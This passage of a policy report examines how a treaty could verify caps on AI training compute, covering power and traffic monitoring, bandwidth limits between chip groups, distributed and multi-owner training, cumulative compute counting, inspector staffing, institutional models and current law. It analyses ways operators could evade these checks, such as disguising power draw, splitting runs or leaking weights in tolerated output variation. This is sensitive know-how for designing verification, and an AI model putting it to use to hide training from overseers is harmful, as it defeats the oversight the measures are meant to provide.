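These results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues had to make their own assumptions about how inference uses power. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. The method would also fail if energy storage in the building evened out the load completely.

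None of these monitors counts FLOP or can distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. They are therefore most useful for a cluster that the operator has declared as inference only. For a cluster that is allowed to train, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check whether the declared jobs took longer or used more power than they should have. Training Chinchilla on H100s, for example, would use about 400 megawatt-hours. If the meters recorded 800 when Chinchilla was the only declared job, the operator would have to explain the other 400.

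### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 clusters declared as inference-only, and 10 of them are secretly training. If the verifier runs Rahman and Tajdari's classifier once on each cluster, it will detect about 10 × 0.989, or nearly all ten, of the training clusters. It will also wrongly flag about 990 × 0.0306, or 30, of the honest clusters, so only about a quarter of the alarms will be real.

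| Monitor, applied once to 1,000 clusters | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, average training job | 10 | 30 |
| Classifier, hardest disguise | 4 | 30 |
| Power meter on the building for one day, most successful disguise (simulated) | 9 | 1 |

The 3.06% false positive rate applies to each 30-second period of readings. A day contains 2,880 such periods, so if every flag counted as an alarm, each honest cluster would cause about 88 false alarms a day. The verifier would have to wait for flags to persist before raising an alarm. Waiting greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are random, but some legitimate jobs may resemble training for as long as they run, and these would still be flagged.

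Monitoring each chip separately makes the false-alarm problem worse. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is about 2.7 a day, so 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. A single alarm is very weak evidence for the true rate, but even a rate a thousand times lower would leave one large operator with 270 false alarms a day.

A second method can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it also wrongly flags 3% of honest clusters, only about one of the 30 false alarms will remain. Two methods that rely on power use probably won't have independent errors, since a job with an unusual power pattern may cause errors in both.

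The first response to an alarm should therefore be something simple, such as requesting the job's records. Sending inspectors to 40 sites to find ten violations might be acceptable once, but not every day.

### Recording fingerprints of the traffic

Network taps let a verifier check the declared work itself. In the design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, all data entering or leaving a data center passes through a gateway. The verifier receives only hashes of the data, so the operator commits to what it sent without revealing it. A check would work as follows:

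1. The gateway computes a hash for each group of data packets and sends it to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the original data and notes which requests and answers belong to each hash.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random.
4. The operator brings the matching requests, answers and model to a secure facility, similar to the trusted cluster that Shavit proposes for replaying training.
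5. The facility repeats the computation, reconstructs the packets and hashes them. If the result matches the stored hash, the operator's account of that traffic is very likely true.

The operator will want proof that the gateway sends the verifier only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues therefore put an optical splitter in the cable that carries them. A splitter divides a beam of light into two copies and has no electronics to tamper with. The operator can compute the same hashes and compare them with its copy of the signal. The verifier checks the operator's equipment in the same way, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

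The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the timing of packets or in the parts of a packet that the hashes don't cover. It sends packets on a fixed schedule and replaces some of their technical details with random numbers. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the gateway combines the two.

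A hash can't be reversed, but the verifier might guess the text behind it. If each hash covered only one token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens a model can produce and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could guess most meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

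As with replays of training segments, the number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on total traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks give the verifier a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If 1% are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and packaging the data more efficiently could greatly reduce it. They expect a demonstration gateway, which nobody has built yet, to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

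These checks can't directly find a forbidden training run that sends no data out of the data center, because such a run leaves no record to sample. They show that the declared work was real, and the verifier can then estimate how much of the chips' time it took. Kimpson reports that power measurements put a much tighter bound on hidden computation when the verifier can also rerun the declared work.

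The gateway can, however, make a forbidden model hard to use. An operator that passed off the model's answers as those of a declared model would risk failing a replay. To move the weights to another site, the operator would have to get them past the gateway, or past guards if someone carried them out on a drive. The operator could still use the model inside the building, and a short answer from it might be valuable.

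Small leaks also remain. Unless replays are exact, the verifier has to tolerate some variation in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token within that tolerance. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so at that rate an operator could leak them in less than eight hours. Exact replay would close this leak, and Cankaya and colleagues note that inference is already exactly repeatable under fixed conditions.

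The verifier would need taps inside the data center to catch training directly. Baker and colleagues propose recording a random sample of the data exchanged between racks, servers or individual chips, and comparing it with what the declared jobs should have produced. These recordings would be much stronger evidence, because a large training run can't avoid internal traffic. But some of the fastest links are proprietary or sit in the same package as the chip, so tapping all of them would require new hardware. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys, and nobody has a complete method for checking such recordings against a declared job.

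### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

A verifier can also make large-scale training impractical by strictly limiting traffic between groups of chips. A company could still run inference for its customers, because each group can run its own copy of the model without communicating with the others. But in ordinary large-scale training, the groups have to combine their gradients after every step, so the limit would slow training enormously.

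*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) illustrates the difference between training and inference traffic with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes, and each copy of the model has to send and receive that much at every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is roughly 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs running inference on the model needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second for text.

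A project supervised by Scher of MIRI's governance team tested the idea on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training language models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters produced an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes (GB) of traffic per second between the servers. Text inference produced roughly 10 kilobytes per second, about 200,000 times less.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second for this setup. Generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of 0.7 MB per second, so a busier image service might exceed the limit. The group of 72 GPUs in the DeepSeek-R1 example would also exceed it. A real limit would have to suit the service, and the operator would have a reason to exaggerate how much bandwidth the service needs.

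Another test used a training method that needs little communication, in which the two servers exchanged results only once every 500 steps. This reduced total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which the monitor detected.

Under a hard limit of 1 MB per second, sending Chinchilla's gradients once would take 39 hours, since they take up 140 GB in a 16-bit format. Exchanging them at each of the run's 620,000 steps would take more than 2,700 years. Exchanging them once every 500 steps would take about five and a half years, which is still impractical, but the limit would give much weaker protection against methods that send even less data.

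The limit does not restrict training inside a single group. The table shows how long a group of 72 chips would take to reach three of the proposed caps at 40% utilisation of each chip's 16-bit rate.

| Group | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 H100s | 13 months | 11 years | 110 years |
| 72 Rubins | 100 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |

Bandwidth limits could therefore help enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but not one of 10^24 unless the groups were much smaller. Smaller groups might not have enough memory to serve the largest models. As chips get faster, the groups would have to shrink further to give the same protection.

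The limit also hinders some legitimate work. Loading a model the size of Chinchilla at 1 MB per second would take 39 hours, so the operator would need an exception. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts. The server would confirm that the model is permitted before passing it on.

Their version runs entirely in software on the operator's own machines, and they acknowledge that the operator could easily falsify its reports. They estimate that an engineering team could install such software in a few weeks. The software may be enough for a company that wants to show good faith, but a treaty would require physical limiters that the verifier can inspect. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the company Amodo has built a prototype that uses separate network processors.

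Inspectors would also have to confirm that no other cables connect the groups. This is much easier than judging whether a chip's firmware can be trusted, though someone would have to recheck the cabling after every repair.

### Comparing and combining the methods

Bandwidth limits are probably closest to practical use, because they need no secure facility for replays and no examples of forbidden work. Traffic fingerprints could provide the most detailed evidence, but they require the most new equipment and the most access to the operator's secrets.

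| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Intrusion | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the chip's counters | tested on up to 8 GPUs | low; no weights or data | that the readings are genuine, and that it can catch new disguises |
| Power measured outside the chip | tested on one GPU; simulated for whole buildings | low; reveals when chips are busy | accuracy in a real data center |
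| Traffic fingerprints with replay | design only | high for sampled work, which goes to a secure facility | that no results leak out, and that no hidden work stays inside |
| Bandwidth limits | tested on four GPUs | low for secrets, but restricts how chips can be used | that real inference fits within the limit and dangerous training does not |

The methods work well together in a cluster declared as inference only. Bandwidth limits would prevent ordinary training across many groups, and power measurements could detect training within one group. Traffic fingerprints would show whether the declared inference was real. To hide a large run, an operator would have to defeat all three, and disguising the power draw would not help send gradients over a low-bandwidth connection.

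A cluster with permission to train can't have strict bandwidth limits, and an alarm that detects training is useless there. The verifier would have to replay parts of the declared runs, check power measurements for unexplained work, and perhaps tap the internal network. It makes sense to keep training and inference in separate clusters. If 80% of an operator's chips ran only inference for customers, the verifier could reserve these more intrusive checks for the other 20%.

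Reinforcement learning makes this division less reliable, because generating the answers a model trains on looks like inference and needs little communication between groups. An operator could generate the answers in its inference clusters and use them to update the model elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether bandwidth limits would prevent this. The verifier would need to know where the generated text goes, and of these methods, only traffic fingerprints could help show that.

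## Training divided among sites, owners and stages

A compute cap limits one training run, so the verifier has to decide which computations belong to the same run. An operator can spread a run over several data centers, share it among several companies, or split it into stages that look like separate runs. A workable rule is to count every computation whose result ends up in the final model's weights, wherever and whenever it took place, though finding them all is difficult.

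### Several sites

Ordinary large-scale training needs fast links because the copies of the model must exchange gradients after each step before any of them can start the next. On a thousand H100s, a step of Chinchilla's training would take about 2.3 seconds, so each copy would need to send its 140 gigabytes of gradients at about 60 gigabytes per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) quotes an average American upload speed of 57 megabits per second. At that speed, a single exchange would take five and a half hours.

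Low-communication methods remove most of this traffic. The best known is DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2023), in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes to the weights, and every copy continues from the result. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says that such methods often reduce communication by a factor of 500. Compressing the updates reduces it further.

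However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation. Rahman estimates that infrequent exchanges waste 2% to 10% of the compute. Averaging many copies that have learned from different data usually wastes more, between 10% and 85% in his simulations.

Few places can supply enough electricity for the largest training runs, which gives AI companies a good reason to divide them among sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, as Google did Gemini 1.5, but neither company has published the distances between those data centers. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and use "decentralised" only for runs in which many contributors supply chips without a central coordinator. No training system was fully decentralised when they wrote.

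The largest published training run over ordinary internet connections that Rahman knew of in May 2026 was *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone could help train without prior approval. It took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about five-sixths of Chinchilla's compute and about half the threshold of the lowest proposed ban. It matched the quality of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, so it was well behind the frontier. An earlier model trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

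Rahman concludes from simulations that training runs above some proposed caps appear feasible on clusters too small to require registration. The simulations extrapolate far beyond the experiments they rely on, which used at most 16 model copies and 16 billion parameters. He considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain at the largest scales.

Splitting a run among sites weakens the search for large buildings more than it weakens the checks on chips. Shavit notes that his scheme still works when a run is split across several data centers, provided they all use monitored chips. A weight snapshot from one site reflects everything that site has received from the others. The operator would therefore have to produce a transcript that includes the other sites' contributions, so a single snapshot could allow the verifier to uncover the whole run.

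A run divided among sites may be harder to stop. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, reports that Meta's Llama 3 run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. After such a failure, a conventional run has to recover from its last checkpoint, but some newer methods let a run continue without the missing machines. Closing one site might therefore not stop a forbidden run at the others.

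### Several owners

Suppose ten companies own 100,000 H100s each and contribute equally to a run of 10^25 FLOP. By Shavit's sampling formula, 760 inspections a year at one company would detect the run with 90% probability if all of it took place there. Because only a tenth of it does, the same inspections would detect it with 21% probability.

Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from their combined chips. Inspecting all ten companies at the original rate restores the 90%, but takes 7,600 inspections instead of 760. The verifier also can no longer audit only the companies it suspects.

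The table extends this to a world stock of 20.2 million H100s, again assuming 90% detection, peak speed, and one snapshot per chip every ten days.

| Threshold | Inspections a year worldwide |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 154,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,400 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,500 |

Shavit considers pooled sampling feasible only for the largest runs. He estimated 232,000 inspections a year for a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP and a future stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The scheme also requires every country with many chips to take part, because a company outside the pool could carry out its share of a training run undetected.

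Cloud computing creates a similar problem, because one customer can rent chips from several providers. Researchers call dividing work this way to stay below a threshold "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers share records so that someone can add the pieces together. Their method has three steps:

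1. Each provider verifies its customers' identities and records every job's total operations, speed and internal bandwidth.
2. It flags a job as possible training if any of these measures exceeds a set level.
3. A central body adds up each customer's flagged jobs across all providers. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.

If a customer's total computation exceeds the legal threshold, the customer faces an inspection. The threshold for flagging a single job has to be far below the legal one. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs at 10^24, so a job that did a hundredth of a forbidden run would be flagged. They argue that disguising a job can add activity but can't remove the computation training needs.

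The method allows many false alarms on the assumption that few customers can afford frontier training. That assumption fails under a low cap. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same ratio would flag jobs of 10^22 FLOP, which a thousand H100s complete in seven hours, and many ordinary customers run jobs of that size. The method also depends on knowing who is behind each account. If several customers cooperate, or one uses several companies as fronts, adding up each customer's work will miss the total.

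Seferis and Fist thought low-communication training was unlikely to defeat their method, partly because the experiments they cited had reached only a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since reached 72 billion. Rahman, by contrast, expects internet traffic to reveal very little. The two views are partly compatible, because a cloud provider can link traffic to a known customer and job, while an internet company sees mostly encrypted data and doesn't know what machines are sending it. Sharing records is therefore much more promising for rented chips than for hidden ones.

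*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government make cloud companies check their customers, and *Governing Through the Cloud* argued that providers should also keep records for regulators. But in June 2026 American providers still had no binding duty to verify customers or share information about them with the government, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The export rule that took effect in November requires more checks, but only for some foreign uses.

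Congress has also considered RASA, a bill on remote access to chips. It would let the government extend export controls to cloud services, and providers would then have to verify buyers and users (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Domestic monitoring could also be subject to the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, warns that courts may treat a provider as an agent of the government if it has no reason of its own to monitor customers' data.

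### Several stages

Developers usually follow pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a cap applied to each stage separately, a developer could exceed it in total by adding stages. Cumulative counting prevents this by including the compute used to train every model whose weights the final one inherited.

Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla, makes two improved versions, averages their weights, and trains the result further. The compute in this example is in units of 10^23 FLOP.

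| Model | Starting point | New compute | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Chinchilla) | random weights | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| B | A | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| C | A | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| D | average of B and C | 1.0 | 10.8 |

Model D's total exceeds 10^24 FLOP, although no single stage comes close to that. The total includes Chinchilla's training only once, even though both B and C descend from it. Adding the totals of B and C would count it twice and give 16.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

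The same procedure works for training divided among sites. In a DiLoCo run, copies of the model repeatedly separate and merge, so the verifier can count the work at every site as part of the final model's ancestry.

Cumulative counting requires the operator to keep a model's transcripts much longer, for as long as anyone trains its descendants. A developer who builds on another company's model also needs that company's record of the compute used to train it. A model downloaded from the internet may have no reliable record, in which case the verifier would have to accept an estimate, preferably a high one.

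A little more training can also push a model just below the cap over it. Without an exemption, a university that fine-tuned such a model for a few hours might break the law. The rule could exempt small additions, but they should still count toward a running total, since enough of them add up to a large run.

Reinforcement learning is harder to cover with the rules because much of it is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that bandwidth limits may therefore barely slow reinforcement learning. Pretraining is still needed to produce the starting model, but a state that already had capable models when it joined an agreement could improve them considerably without another pretraining run.

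Cumulative counting can include the generated answers, but the verifier then has to know which ones were generated for training, since the same model on the same chips may also be answering customers. Ordinary commercial use would eventually exhaust the cap if every answer counted, while excluding all answers would miss much of the compute in reinforcement learning. It seems most sensible to count only the answers used to update the model and any discarded ones generated for the same purpose, but this depends heavily on the operator's records.

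*The Closing Window* warns that the sharp distinction between training and inference holds for current methods but may blur. Some models also become more capable when they use more computation on each answer, and a cap on training compute does not limit that computation. If a model is already dangerous, the verifier may have to monitor inference too, even on clusters of a few GPUs.

### What the repairs cost

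The most direct response to training on small clusters is to lower the size at which a cluster must be registered. Halving the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would at least double the number of unregistered clusters a run needs. But a limit below eight would cover single standard servers in universities and small companies, so the verifier would have to deal with far more owners.

Limiting memory is less intrusive. A cluster's memory, as well as its speed, affects how large a model it can train efficiently, and chips of the same speed can have different amounts of memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a second test to the draft treaty. A cluster would need registration if it had more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

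MIRI claimed in April that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secret distributed training and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper a month later estimated the same increase in sites but about 50% extra cost for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both cost estimates come from simulations, and the lower one is probably the safer basis for policy. The limit makes a violation harder but not impossible.

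Rahman expects little burden on honest users, since a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is under the limit. That will change as chips improve. Eight of NVIDIA's Rubin chips have about 2,300 gigabytes and the computing power of 32 H100s, so one such server exceeds both limits. The treaty would then have to require registration of single servers or raise limits that were deliberately set low.

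Chip tracking is more useful when a run is divided, because more chips are needed to make up for the wasted computation. If division wastes half the compute, a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000. That is still only 0.1% of the world's stock, so the register has to be very accurate. Location checks could help, since the verifier would notice if many chips stopped reporting at once.

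Rahman also discusses chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed, and chips that can communicate at high speed only within an approved group. Either could prevent unapproved clusters from training together. Current chips have neither feature, and many older ones can't be upgraded. Operators can combine different types of chip in one run, so old unregistered chips remain useful alongside new ones.

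Financial records offer evidence that doesn't depend on the chips. A private company that secretly equips many sites has to pay for hardware, buildings and staff, and auditors can compare these payments with its declared business. This works best for large runs. Under the lowest proposed caps, spending on a prohibited run could look like an ordinary server budget, and a government can hide much larger sums in a classified budget.

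Informants become more useful as an operation grows, because each site needs people to install and maintain the machines. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project, and they decide independently, a team of ten has a 10% chance of exposing it and a team of 300 has a 95% chance. If fear of prison lowers each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the larger team's chance falls to 26%. Protecting informants costs little, but the protection has to reach people in the country that is cheating.

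Rahman notes that the US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, and suggests a similar scheme for unauthorised training. He also recommends short-notice inspections, which the United States and Russia could each carry out 18 times a year under their last nuclear arms treaty. Since a training run may continue after losing one site, inspectors should visit several suspected sites at once.

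His ratings of the main countermeasures show how much depends on who is cheating.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Rewards and protection for informants | high | low | very low |
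| Memory limit | medium | medium | low |
| Inspections at short notice | medium | medium | low |

These are one researcher's judgements, not test results. He rates no single measure as highly effective against a state, so a treaty would need several.

### Does division defeat a cap?

Ansari cites Milton Mueller as the strongest sceptic of compute governance. Mueller regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing, which governments could control only by controlling all computing infrastructure. Ansari doesn't go that far, but warns that if distributed training keeps improving, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs.

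Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication methods allow a run's chips to be in different places but don't change how many it needs. Companies with large data centers can adopt the same methods and will probably stay ahead. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a large distributed operation secret under its proposed treaty, because too many chips would be missing and too many people would know.

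MIRI's argument is convincing for a company attempting a very large run, but much less so for a state or when the cap is low. A run just above 10^24 FLOP needs few chips and few people, even if dividing the training wastes half the compute. That waste may also shrink as compression improves. Rahman's simulator originally used a compression factor of 16 for updates, but Covenant-72B achieved 146 with little loss of quality.

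Slowness is a weaker deterrent under a treaty than it is today. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, T is about four and a half months, because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better technology. If a treaty slowed all three as much as Rahman assumes, T would rise to about two years. An operator could then afford a slow, divided run, though its staff would also have two years in which to report it.

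## Who would inspect, at what cost, and what exists today

All of these checks need inspectors whose employer both sides accept. Shavit thought the number of inspectors would be manageable. He estimated that a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP would require 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming a future chip stock. If each inspector examines 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021.

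### How many inspectors

The table applies Shavit's calculation to 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The pay levels come from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which compares inspection rules across 33 arms control treaties. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

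| Threshold | Inspectors | Yearly pay at $130,000 each | Yearly pay at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5.76 × 10^23 FLOP) | 2,700 | $350 million | $1.35 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,500 | $200 million | $750 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 150 | $20 million | $75 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15 | $2 million | $7.5 million |

These figures use Shavit's other settings: 90% detection, one snapshot per chip every ten days, monthly inspection rounds, and chips running at peak speed. They also depend on the register being complete and on inspectors always noticing tampering.

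Covering all runs above the cap, instead of only those at least twice its size, doubles the number of inspectors, while assuming a realistic utilisation of 40% cuts it by 60%. Together, these corrections reduce the 1,500 inspectors for 10^24 FLOP to about 1,200. Growth in the world's computing power matters more, because each doubling also doubles the staff required.

The least certain assumption is that one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, or four to five every working day. Shavit considers this realistic, especially if operators bring the chips to a central place. If the inspectors travel instead, the number of sites can matter more than the number of chips.

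If the world's chips were split evenly among 500 data centers, the monthly sample of about 1,270 chips under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would include at least one chip from more than 90% of the sites. Inspectors would then have to make about 5,600 visits a year. The IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year, or 11 per inspector. At that rate, the visits would take about 500 people instead of 15.

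The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues needs even more staff, because it initially gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a precedent. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A team of 30 at each of 500 data centers would require 15,000 inspectors, ten times as many as random sampling requires for the same cap. Scher and colleagues hope to reduce the number of inspections later with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

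### What the salaries leave out

Inspectors' pay is probably a small part of the total cost. If the verifier replays 1% of all the work done on the world's chips, the trusted clusters would need about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so these clusters would cost about $6.3 billion. They would last several years, but even a quarter of that cost per year is several times the yearly pay of 1,500 inspectors.

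Inspections also take chips out of use. Suppose an operator has to send an eight-chip server to a neutral site for a week whenever the verifier selects one of its chips. At a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, about 240,000 chips would be away at any time, or 1.2% of the world's stock. At 10^25 FLOP, the share would fall to 0.1%.

Shavit's count also excludes the people who would monitor the chip factories, keep the register, take sample chips apart in laboratories, and investigate transcripts that fail a replay. Enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP could easily cost several billion dollars a year in total. That is a large budget for an international agency, but small compared with the roughly $630 billion that the monitored chips would cost at the same price per H100.

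Inspectors may be harder to hire than to fund. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that arms control bodies usually recruit from fields with few private employers, whereas AI companies would want to hire the inspectors away. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. Dividing the work would reduce the problem. Technicians can read serial numbers and look for tampering, so only the staff who study transcripts and design tests need the skills that are so expensive to hire.

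An AI inspectorate would also have to keep rewriting its procedures. The chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have barely changed, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months.

### Institutional models

The existing treaties and the proposals for AI differ on who may demand an inspection, how a state can protect its secrets, and what happens after an unexplained result. The table includes an example agreement that Daley uses to think through verification. This agreement would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them, but would not limit their size.

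| Regime | Who can start an inspection | Protection of secrets | After an unexplained result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | the agency, routinely at declared sites and by special request elsewhere | staff owe confidentiality, and states can refuse individual inspectors | the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW) | the organisation at declared sites; any member state at any site in another member state | the host can cover equipment and restrict access to parts of the site | members can suspend the state's rights, recommend collective measures or turn to the UN |
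| Nuclear test ban (not yet in force) | any member state, if 30 of the 51 executive council members agree | similar to the chemical convention | similar to the chemical convention |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | inspectors have ongoing access to monitored chips; challenge inspections help find others | no complete protection; the proposal accepts some risk of leaks | sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the forbidden project |
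| Daley's example | a joint technical secretariat, when evidence suggests a violation | the secretariat sees only specified records, and the host can check what it keeps | graduated steps, such as more inspections or loss of market access |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The test ban treaty instead requires a majority to approve the inspection. A compute cap needs something closer to the chemical rule, because a training run could easily finish before a council agreed to an inspection. A hundred thousand H100s complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

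No state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this partly to the political consequences of accusing a country with a powerful ally. They propose that unusual readings from a monitoring network should trigger AI inspections automatically. No country would then have to accuse another, but there would be many false alarms, so the first automatic step would have to be a request for records.

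Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties between two states nearly always let the parties inspect each other. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors about half the time, because hundreds of states can't easily coordinate mutual inspections and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The researchers recommend a new body modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with continuous monitoring like that of the nuclear test ban treaty, which has 337 facilities.

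Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China would also verify compliance independently. At first, only those two would sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement. This reflects who has the power to make an agreement work, but it leaves the council with no neutral majority to settle the dispute if one accuses the other. Each state would presumably rely on its own intelligence and decide for itself how to respond.

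Nuclear safeguards show how little an inspectorate can do by itself. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspicious sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

With AI, the time between detection and harm may be much shorter. Daley warns that a regime gives no warning if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. He therefore wants evidence from the chips during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance. Graduated penalties also let a verifier with ambiguous evidence order more inspections without declaring the agreement broken.

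### How long preparation would take

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they consider workable needs specialised monitoring hardware in data centers and a trusted cluster similar to the one Shavit proposes.

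The estimate is deliberately cautious. It assumes that developers can train large models across small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules cover even computing by armies and intelligence agencies. A high cap that affects only a few companies' largest clusters would probably take less time. The five years begin when governments commit serious money and staff, so if they started in early 2027, the regime would be ready around 2032.

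According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but operators will probably be able to get around monitoring on or next to the chips until research makes substantial progress. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and paid attempts to defeat the monitoring equipment, so that governments have tested tools when they need them.

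A treaty that took effect soon would therefore have to rely at first on cameras, informants and inspectors who count chips, and add better instruments later. Governments can build those instruments before a treaty takes effect. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban treaty, for example, is running even though that treaty has not entered into force.

### Legal powers in December 2026

Ansari examined the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026. The powers that have taken effect since then give officials better access to developers' own compute figures, but do not give them a separate measurement.

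The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 allow it to demand a developer's technical documents, which must include the compute used for training. They also allow it to have experts evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. Under Article 101, it can fine developers, including for false answers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

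With these powers, the Commission could count a model's weights, compare the reported data with the reported compute, and catch a careless lie. It would have much more trouble finding a training run that the developer never reported, because it has no register of chips to sample and no logs to read.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes duties similar to those of California's SB 53. Neither law creates a body that measures training runs. Illinois will require audits from 2028. These would come closer to verification if auditors are allowed to compare a developer's claims with its data-center records. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only with their developers' agreement.

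At the federal level, the United States has a voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In the one-page document, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

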